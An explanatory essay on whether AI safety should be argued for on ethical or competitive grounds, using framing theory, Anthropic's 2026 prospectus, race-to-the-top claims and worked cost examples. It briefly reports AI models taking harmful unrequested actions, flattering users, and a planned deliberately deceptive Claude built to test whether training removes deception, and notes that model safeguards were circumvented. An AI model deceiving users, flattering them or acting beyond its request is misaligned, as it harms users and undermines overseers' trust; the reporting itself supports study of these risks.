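# Arguing for AI safety as competitive advantage, in AI companies and governments

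## What does it mean to argue for AI safety from competitive advantage?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It takes time and money, so people who want a company or government to adopt a safety measure have to argue for it. Some argue on moral grounds. Others argue from competitive advantage, saying that the measure will help whoever adopts it win customers, hire good researchers or stay ahead of a rival country. A person who believes both arguments may still have to choose which one to make.

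Suppose that a company has finished training a new AI model, the program behind a product such as a chatbot. Some of its engineers want to hold back the release for four weeks and use the time to test the model for dangerous behaviour. They could put the case to the company's directors, or to a minister with the power to order a delay, in any of these ways:

- The model could hurt people. If it has a dangerous flaw, strangers will bear the damage, and the company owes it to them to look first.
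- Customers buy what they trust. A hospital or a bank will prefer a supplier that can show test results, and a public failure would cost more than a month of lost sales.
- The country needs reliable systems in order to lead. Its firms, ministries and armed forces will take up AI sooner if the AI works.

In each version, the engineers recommend the same four weeks and the same tests, and change only the reason they give the listener.

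### Framing and kinds of reason

Framing means presenting the same measure with one reason rather than another, so that different considerations seem to count. The communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". He says a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. When the engineers talk about strangers, the problem is injury and the judgement is that causing it would be wrong. When they talk about customers, the remedy is the same, but the problem is lost sales and there is no moral judgement. Entman thought that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

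In the best-known framing experiment, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

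*Framing Theory*, an overview of the research, distinguishes equivalency frames, which put logically identical content in different words, from emphasis frames, which emphasize different considerations that may each be relevant. The disease experiment used equivalency frames, so people who change their answer when the wording changes look inconsistent. The engineers' arguments for the four-week delay are emphasis frames. A director who is indifferent to the argument about strangers but interested in the one about customers is responding to two different claims, either of which could be true while the other is false.

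An ethical reason for a safety measure is based on what the decision-maker owes to the people the system could harm, whether or not the measure benefits the decision-maker. A strategic reason is that the measure advances the interests of the firm or state that takes it. Strategic reasons include commercial reasons, which appeal to revenue, customers, staff, liability or reputation, and national-interest reasons, which appeal to a state's security, economic growth or lead over rivals. A typical premise for a national-interest reason is the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that successful adoption of AI will be a determining factor in national strength. Anyone who accepts that premise and believes that testing makes adoption go better has a national-interest reason for the four weeks of testing.

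Ethical and commercial reasons for safety differ most where there are externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the one whose decision causes them. If the untested model gives thousands of users bad medical advice, most of the harm falls on the users and their families. The company has an ethical reason to prevent all of that harm, but it has a commercial reason only to the extent that the harm would lose it money through lawsuits or lost contracts. The size of those losses largely determines when safety is profitable.

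### Instrumental and normative justification

Business scholars had drawn much the same line long before anyone applied it to AI. Stakeholder theory is the view that a company should attend to the interests of everyone whom it affects, such as employees, customers and suppliers, and not only to those of its shareholders. In a 1995 paper, Donaldson and Preston asked what could justify accepting it. An instrumental justification would be that companies run this way do better financially. A normative justification would be that the interests of all stakeholders have value in themselves, so that a company ought to respect them. They also considered a descriptive justification, that managers in fact behave this way. In the case of the delay, the strategic reasons are instrumental and the ethical reason is normative. (The descriptive counterpart would be "every serious developer tests for four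 weeks", which reports a custom and leaves open whether it is a good one.)

Donaldson and Preston held that the normative justification is the core of stakeholder theory. As part of their evidence, they observed that few of their colleagues would give up the theory even if the instrumental case for it failed, as Egels-Zandén and Sandberg report in *Distinctions in Descriptive and Instrumental Stakeholder Theory*. The same test applies to the engineers. If a market survey showed that customers don't care about testing and the engineers still wanted the four weeks, that would show their view had not rested on the argument about customers, though they may have sincerely believed it.

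An argument from advantage also has to show that safety pays, which the moral argument does not. Egels-Zandén and Sandberg point out that "instrumental stakeholder theory" can name a research question (does this kind of management pay?) or a hypothesis (it does pay). Someone who tells directors that testing wins customers is asserting the hypothesis, and sales figures can refute it. For stakeholder management in general, Egels-Zandén and Sandberg judged the hypothesis only partly supported. Most studies seemed to find a positive link between a company's social and financial performance, but others found a negative link or none. The ethical reason also depends on facts, since nobody owes strangers a test that would find nothing, but it does not depend on sales.

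### The speaker's reason, the speaker's motive and the listener's reason

An engineer who argues for AI safety by talking about market share may care about something else. The reason she gives, her motive for speaking and the reason that persuades her listener can all differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, for which somebody acts. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks that will reduce child obesity. That reduction is a normative reason for the tax and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. People can also see two reasons for an action and act on only one of them.

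So an engineer who worries about the strangers may tell the directors about the hospital contract, because she expects them to listen to that. One director may vote for the delay because he agrees about the contract, and another because he fears a headline. Nobody has lied, and the minutes will record a single decision. Conversely, a company that expects to profit from a delay may present it as a duty. Entman made the related point that the frame that guides a receiver's thinking may not be the one in the text or the one the communicator intended.

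How much the motive matters depends on what one wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who runs into a burning house and rescues a child in the hope of praise and a reward. The child is safe, yet most of us would withhold some credit from the rescuer. Similarly, for the people this model might harm, the test matters more than the motive, at least for this model. The company's reasons are useful evidence of whether it will test the next one, but they are hard to observe. Egels-Zandén and Sandberg note that a company can behave as stakeholder theory recommends without believing any of it, and that research on whether responsible conduct pays has almost exclusively measured behaviour rather than managers' reasoning.

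Philosophers disagree about what gives a person a reason to act, and the answer affects how much a strategic framing contributes. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motivations he already has. If Williams was right, a director who cares only about returns may have no reason to protect strangers except the one the engineer gives him by mentioning the hospital contract. Some followers of Kant reply that sound deliberation would lead anyone to do what is morally right, whatever he wanted at the start. On their view, the director had a good reason all along and was failing to respond to it.

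### Where ethical and strategic reasons overlap

Some harms would reach the developer too. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the company's directors, staff and owners would face it along with everyone else. They therefore have both ethical and self-interested reasons to avoid such a catastrophe, and "this could kill us all" can express both.

Self-interest and ethics both give a developer reason to be careful, but the self-interested reason can be much weaker. A developer that releases early may keep all the gain from being first while bearing only a small share of the harm if disaster follows.

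Governments' reasons are even harder to sort, because a state owes protection to its own citizens. A minister who orders the four weeks to keep them safe acts on both an ethical reason and a national-interest reason. The two reasons differ for users abroad. The same flaw can harm them too, but national interest alone is no reason to protect them unless their suffering also harms the nation.

### Safety and security

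When people argue for AI safety from competitive advantage, they often say "security" instead of "safety". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the terms by intent, defining safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and security as its resilience against deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with the sending of a message. If random noise corrupts the message, a checksum, which is a short number computed from the message, will reveal the error. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a cryptographic code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but open to hackers, while a medical system with well-guarded data can be unsafe because it is biased.

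*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that the system does to the world outside it, and security concerns harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. Under these definitions, an attacker who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions causes a security failure, and the injury that follows is a matter of safety. Many people use "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues observe that the *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under the term. The broader sense is more convenient for arguments about whether to take a measure at all. In that sense, safety is the prevention of harm from any cause, and security is protection against an adversary.

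Whether the goal is called "safety" or "national security" affects which tests seem worth four weeks. One test might check whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model, and another whether the model gives wrong drug doses. Both plainly qualify as safety tests, but if the goal is national security, the theft test looks urgent and someone has to explain why the drug-dose test is relevant. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, warned that once a term is widely accepted, people who use a different one risk losing credibility with their audience.

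### What a strategic framing can do

A strategic framing can add a reason to support a safety measure. A director who was already uneasy about the strangers now also has the hospital contract to consider, and the two reasons together may change a vote that neither would have changed alone. A director who felt no unease now has one reason to support the measure. People who argue from advantage generally hope for this effect, and it is logically possible because a measure can be both right and profitable.

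A strategic reason can also displace an ethical one, meaning that the ethical reason weakens or disappears, in people's thinking or in official texts, after the strategic reason is given. The directors might come to think of testing as a sales cost and stop asking who could get hurt. Or a company policy that once named the people at risk might name only the customers two drafts later. Philosophers have noticed that the strength of combined reasons is not always the sum of their separate strengths, so we shouldn't assume that two reasons are stronger than one. We would need experiments and comparisons of documents over time to learn how often displacement happens.

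Somebody can also reverse the argument, which means using a strategic reason first offered for a safety measure to argue against that measure. Suppose the minister has accepted that the country must lead. A lobbyist then tells him that four weeks of testing would give the rival time to catch up. The lobbyist has kept the engineers' premise and drawn the opposite conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more generally that policymakers who conflate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

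Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using talk of an arms race to justify lower safety thresholds, and so more risk, than defence and other safety-critical systems have long had to meet. They object partly on strategic grounds, arguing that untested AI in defence systems would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit and so damage US national security. Accepting the national interest as the standard therefore means that supporters and opponents of lower thresholds must both argue about advantage, but it does not settle which side is right.

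These effects can occur together, in different listeners or in the same listener at different times. The choice of framing also matters after the meeting, because a strategic reason for a safety measure holds only while the measure brings an advantage. Suppose the directors approve the four-week delay because customers ask for test results. A year later a competitor releases an untested model, nothing goes wrong, and the customers switch to it. The commercial reason for the delay is gone, and directors persuaded only by that reason have no grounds for resisting a cut to one week. The ethical reason remains, because the danger to strangers hasn't changed. But it doesn't persuade directors who never accepted it, and with a board of such directors the engineers might not have got the four weeks in the first place.

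## How do AI companies argue that safety is good for business?

AI companies have made six main commercial arguments for safety. They argue that customers prefer models they can control, that some techniques make a model both safer and more useful, that a safety mission attracts staff, and that accidents cost money. They also argue that a company that starts early on safety can influence later rules, and that its rivals will copy whatever succeeds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made some version of all six. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021.

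In October 2026 Anthropic had to put its case to investors. To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, about a month after Reuters saw a confidential draft. Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range on 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November at prices that valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

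A company writes a prospectus to sell shares, but SEC rules also require it to describe the main factors that make those shares a risky investment, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list even dangers that its managers think are remote. Long lists are common, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SEC staff can also ask a company to expand its discussion of risks before the filing becomes public, so an outsider who compares drafts can't be sure whether a change came from the regulator or from management. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* acknowledges this limit in its own comparison.

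Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages of its IPO prospectus, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. SpaceX's list, a few months earlier, took about 38 pages. When Anthropic warns in such a list that safety work may slow it down, the warning is good evidence that its lawyers thought the risk was material, but weak evidence of how much delay its managers would accept.

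### Customers who want control

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. If he is right, a bank that chooses a supplier purely for its own convenience also rewards that supplier for making its models safer for everyone else.

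The argument that safety is good for business suits Anthropic because of who its customers are. Amodei said in Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, that most of the company's revenue came from other firms that build its models into their own products. Those firms answer to their own customers when a model misbehaves, so they have a reason to ask about reliability before they buy.

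In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and said it believed that "the market will reward it". Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that sentence alongside an admission that the returns on Anthropic's safety spending are unclear. Anthropic had been more confident in its published list of values, where it wrote "and the market agrees", a claim about the present rather than the prediction it gave investors.

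The filing also contains evidence that customers pay for new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In the draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers like these could force a supplier to be careful if they cared enough about safety, but they could just as easily force it to hurry. The prospectus doesn't show which they do.

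### Techniques that make a model safer and more useful

The standard example is OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, which had been trained to continue text and often didn't do what the user wanted. They first trained it on good answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjusted the first model to give answers that the second model predicted people would prefer.

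Human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models also made up facts less often, and they produced less toxic text when the researchers asked for respectful answers. A manager who adopts such a technique can make a model safer without giving up sales.

The same experiments showed a limit to this overlap. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, the new models produced more of it than GPT-3 did, because they had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. Customers will pay for obedience because they benefit from it, but protecting other people sometimes requires a model to refuse, and a company needs a different commercial reason for those refusals.

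In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that publishing models for anyone to download would benefit Meta, partly because outside developers would improve the tools built around them. He also argued that it would be safer, because more people could inspect the systems. Anthropic does not publish its models this way, and it presents control over access as a safeguard. Both companies say that the safer policy is also good for their business, but they recommend opposite policies. Either at least one of them is wrong about which policy is safer, or the answer depends on the model.

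Anthropic also reverses the argument and claims that a successful business helps safety. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, published by Vox in 2023, described the company's view that it can lead on safety only by building advanced models. Vox watched the researcher Evan Hubinger plan a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, so that his team could test whether standard training removes the deception. This experiment requires a model capable of deception. OpenAI's 2018 charter took a similar position, declaring that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge.

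The second argument justifies far more than the first. Training a model on human preferences is a specific measure, and a company can check whether it made the model safer. But if safety research needs frontier models, a company has a safety reason for almost anything that keeps it at the frontier, including raising money and releasing products.

### Staff who care about the mission

AI companies compete hard for the few people who can build advanced models. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and had earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, so a small advantage in recruiting could be worth a lot. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company's public quarrels with the White House had mostly improved its safety-first reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire.

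A company can lose researchers who think it neglects safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

The founders told investors in the prospectus that Anthropic is "a deeply values-driven organization". That helps with recruiting, but employees who join for those values may resign or criticize the company publicly if they think it falls short of them. Anthropic's researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, weeks before the share offering, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

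### The cost of an accident

The argument from accidents is the oldest of the six. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, warned that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that would damage its brands and reduce demand. Microsoft warned investors the same year that offering AI that people found controversial might harm its reputation. Like Anthropic's, both statements were legally required risk factors, and neither company was announcing a change of policy.

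The first risk factor in Anthropic's S-1 is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. The company warned that failing to manage such risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage warning that Anthropic might discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, and would then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Anthropic also doubted that it could buy enough insurance, telling investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident.

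A company's commercial reason to invest in safety depends partly on whether it can insure itself. If it could insure itself fully, the price of the policy would reflect each year how much its own carelessness might cost. Without such a policy, it bears the losses itself, but only until its assets run out. A catastrophe could do far more damage than that to other people, and the excess remains an externality.

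Anthropic can also lose money through someone else's mistake. In a warning reproduced in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it wrote that a serious incident with any advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did not cause the incident. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to care how its rivals behave, and it can support rules that bind them or get them to copy its practices.

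### Helping to write the rules

A company that has already tested a safety practice can offer it to legislators as a model. Amodei did so at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Anthropic had just published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous model abilities, and he described such policies as a prototype for regulation. In 2025 the company endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to disclose more about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and several other developers were already doing, and that without a legal requirement, developers might be tempted to cut back on these practices to compete.

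A rule based on a company's existing practice benefits that company commercially, because it costs the company little and stops rivals from saving money by doing less. David Sacks, then an adviser on AI to President Trump, thought this benefit was the purpose. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to serve itself, and of using exaggerated warnings that hurt startups.

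Amodei replied that the bill applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves startups out. He said he would prefer a single national standard, but that supporting the state bill was a practical step while Congress did nothing. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, called the accusation "perplexing". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, The Decoder's report on the exchange, says Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly.

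The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about startups, at least for this bill. It doesn't answer the wider charge that the bill favours Anthropic over other large developers. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. Whether it is good depends on how much it helps the people at risk and how much it burdens everyone else, and knowing Anthropic's motives doesn't help much in judging either.

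Other companies have proposed stricter rules that invite the same suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, and Microsoft's *Governing AI* proposed licences later that month. Sacks's objection applies more strongly to these proposals, because a licence requirement would probably burden small competitors more than a disclosure rule that exempts them.

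### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a company that competes successfully on safety will make its rivals copy its safety practices. It calls this the "race to the top", lists it among its company values, and says it wants developers to have to compete over who builds the safest systems. The argument responds to a claim companies often make, that they cannot be careful while their rivals are not.

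Amodei explained how this might work in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, using the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Anthropic invested in it early, when it had no commercial use. The work attracted researchers, and Amodei encouraged new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Some of those companies then started interpretability teams. He thought some had found the research inspiring and others did not want to look less responsible than a competitor.

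Amodei accepted that Anthropic loses its advantage once others copy it and must then find a new one. The race to the top is therefore an unusual commercial argument, because if it works, shareholders lose the advantage they paid for while the public keeps the benefit. A shareholder who cares only about returns would want the company to develop safety practices that attract customers and are hard to copy. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei gave new shareholders an ethical reason, saying that the aim was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

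Supporters of the idea can point to the order in which companies published their safety policies. Anthropic's came out in September 2023, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. This sequence is consistent with the companies copying each other. However, governments had also asked for such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies each promised to publish one by the following February, so Meta may have published its framework to keep that promise.

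The theory also requires the careful company to do well, because rivals are unlikely to copy a company that fails. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had shown that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". The company's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year supports the claim of commercial success. It doesn't show that care caused the success, and a rival might reasonably conclude that Anthropic's models sold because they were good at writing software. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures.

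### What Anthropic told investors safety would cost

The law required Anthropic to discuss how safety can be a disadvantage, which a company that promotes safety only as an advantage would otherwise have no reason to admit. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic told investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. In the September draft, Anthropic called safety work resource-intensive and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety, though it had said earlier that month that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

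Anthropic also told investors that it might choose to bear such costs. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An independent trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Anthropic warned in the draft that this structure could lead to decisions against its financial interests, even in the long term, which suggests that the company does not assume safety will always be profitable.

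Speaking up about safety can also hurt a company's business. Anthropic said that its positions on AI safety might lead the authorities to single it out for investigations, uneven enforcement, or worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that such pressure could affect which models it releases and whether partners keep working with it. Political figures and regulators had already criticised its views, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. By then the company had been through a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The reputation that helps Anthropic recruit engineers can therefore lose it government business, and Anthropic does not estimate in its prospectus which effect is larger.

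Most newspapers found these warnings startling, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, read the filing closely and found it too mild. He noted that Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats the difficulty of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical matter. He thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also noted that Anthropic presented using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with its rivals.

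The two reactions are compatible because they compare the prospectus with different things. It mentions extinction, which few if any other prospectuses do, but it is restrained compared with the essay Amodei had published six weeks earlier, which urged the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic would give up more for safety than it wanted to tell prospective shareholders, whereas critics usually complain that companies exaggerate their virtue. If he is right, the commercial framing has made the company's commitment look smaller than it is. The alternative is that the prospectus is accurate and the essay exaggerated the commitment.

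Anthropic said little in public about such readings before the offering. It declined to answer a sceptical columnist's questions for Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, citing the rules that restrict what companies may say during a share sale. On the first day of trading, the day after Anthropic set its share price, Amodei was much blunter than the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Amodei was not replying to Mowshowitz, but he made the kind of commitment that Mowshowitz had found missing.

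### Does believing in safety restrain a company?

Some critics regard the warnings as advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is impressive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the alarm in September 2026 might be public relations by companies about to sell shares. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, sympathises with this view but offers a different explanation that does not assume anyone is insincere.

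In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said its hacking abilities made it too dangerous for the public. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Someone soon found a way around the safeguards, and the US government barred foreigners from using the models. Anthropic responded by shutting them off for everyone, but objected that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. Thompson, a business analyst, asks why a company that believed its own warnings would release the model at all, and then fight a government that was restricting it.

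Thompson argues that competitors quickly imitate a new model and sell something similar for less, so a developer that wants lasting profits needs a direct relationship with users. This gives every developer a strong incentive to release its best work. In his account, Anthropic differs in how it justifies doing so. Because it believes in its own commitment to safety, it feels entitled to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. If the most careful company ought to lead, then whatever keeps Anthropic in the lead seems to contribute to safety.

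Thompson's criticism already assumes that Anthropic is sincere, so defending its sincerity doesn't answer him. A better defence would be a case in which the mission made Anthropic give up something a purely commercial company would have kept. One candidate is its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for certain purposes. The dispute over Fable is a poor example, because Anthropic was arguing for wider access to its own product. Semafor observed at the time that Anthropic's defenders risked losing the moral high ground when they argued that Fable was not uniquely good at finding security flaws in software.

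Amodei has been open about the reasoning that worries Thompson. In 2025 he hoped Anthropic's commercial weight would help him influence the direction of the industry. On the day of the listing he said the money strengthened the company's position and its resolve to do the right thing, and Thompson would probably accept that he meant it.

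## When is safety in a company's own interest?

A safety measure is in a company's interest if it saves or earns the company more than it costs. The expected saving is the fall in the probability of an accident, multiplied by what the accident would cost the company. Customers may also pay a premium for the safer product. So the company gains when:

(fall in accident probability × company's own loss) + customer premium > cost of the measure

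Society's condition adds the losses of everyone else:

(fall in accident probability × (company's own loss + everyone else's losses)) + customer premium > cost of the measure

The engineers' four-week delay can benefit society even if it loses the company money. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing would cut the risk of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that the delay would cost the company $400 million, mostly in lost sales. An accident would cost the company $10 billion and other people $200 billion. The company's expected saving from testing is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it would lose $300 million overall. Society's expected saving is 1 percent of $210 billion, or $2.1 billion, which far exceeds the cost of the delay, but a company that considers only its own finances would still skip the testing.

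Now suppose hospitals and banks will pay $350 million more in total for a tested model. The company gains $450 million from testing, and the delay costs $400 million, so it tests. Then a rival announces a similar model. Customers who would have waited four weeks may leave for good, which raises the cost of the delay to $600 million, and the company drops the test again.

| Situation | Expected saving on accidents | Customer premium | Cost of delay | Company's net result | Decision |
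|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | $100M | $0 | $400M | −$300M | Skip the test |
| Customers pay for testing | $100M | $350M | $400M | +$50M | Test |
| A rival is close behind | $100M | $350M | $600M | −$150M | Skip the test |

The model is equally dangerous in all three rows. The rival's arrival also costs society less than it costs the company, because some of the $600 million is revenue that goes to the rival instead, and customers still get an AI model.

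A company's own loss from harm it causes depends on whether anyone can trace the harm back to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A hospital that gets a wrong dose from a chatbot knows whom to sue, but probably nobody will sue over a chatbot that makes a million people slightly worse at judging medical advice.

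Even a company that would lose everything in the worst accidents has too little incentive to prevent them. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. When Anthropic listed at about $2 trillion, avoiding a 1 percent risk of losing the whole company was worth $20 billion to its shareholders as investors. That would pay for a great deal of testing, but it is less than a thousandth of what the same reduction in risk would be worth to the American public.

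### What buyers can see

The customer premium in the example depends on customers knowing which models are safer. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars on sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car withdraw it. Buyers realise that most of the remaining cars are bad and offer less, until only bad cars are for sale, even though buyers would have paid $9,000 for a car they knew was good.

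Buyers of AI can judge some kinds of quality for themselves. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' letters will find out within weeks how often the model invents facts or ignores instructions. The bank can then switch suppliers, so developers have a commercial reason to fix such faults. Buyers would find it much harder to notice a cut in the risk of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. If one company runs the test in the example and another skips it, there is a 97 percent chance that neither has an accident. Their safety records then look the same, but the company that skipped the test has released its model four weeks earlier.

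Even a customer who could tell which product was safer might not pay more for it. The bank would bear only a tiny part of a $200 billion accident, so it has little more reason than the developer to pay to prevent one. An outside auditor who published reliable test results would remove the ignorance that Akerlof described, but not the externality.

Akerlof also discussed how markets cope with hidden quality through guarantees, brand names and licences. A developer can credibly guarantee that its service will stay online, but not that it will pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. A brand name helps customers who buy often enough to learn from experience, but they can't learn this way about an event that hasn't happened yet.

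The car industry is often cited as proof that safety can sell. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* contrasts Ford, which promoted safety and then scaled the campaign back, with Volvo, which built a famous brand on it. Henry Ford II reportedly complained about one of his executives, Robert McNamara, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." AI Frontiers wants American AI to have its "Volvo moment". But an AI developer that asks customers to pay for protecting strangers against a remote danger has a harder sale than Ford did, because car buyers could see a seat belt and it protected them personally.

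There is little data on whether buyers pay more for safer AI models. Newer models are often both safer and more capable, so a higher price or a jump in sales doesn't show which quality customers wanted. There is equally little evidence on whether investors punish companies for incidents. Anthropic had no public share price before November 2026, and OpenAI still had none. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta earn much of their revenue from other products, which makes the effect of an AI incident on their share prices hard to isolate. Investors valued Anthropic highly despite 93 pages of risk warnings, but nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings. The $350 million premium is therefore the least certain number in the example, and most commercial arguments for safety rely on a similar estimate.

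### Relying on a race to the top

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, the work of making a model do what people intend. This is plausible for faults that users notice. For example, when users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, Sam Altman promised within days that fixes were coming.

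Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, drew a more cautious lesson that same week in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He accepted that upset customers push companies to fix untrustworthy models, and that once one company finds a fix, its competitors must find one too. But he distinguished pressure to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. He said the unsolved part is getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he called the "adoption problem". His example was the 17-month gap between Anthropic's safety framework and Meta's.

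Adler wanted to keep the race to the top but pair it with minimum practices that would bind every frontier developer, which he called lifting up the floor. He acknowledged that Anthropic had never, to his knowledge, claimed that competition was enough. His argument is strongest for catastrophes. If nine developers test for a dangerous ability and a tenth does not, customers of the nine get a better product, but everyone is still exposed to the risk from the tenth.

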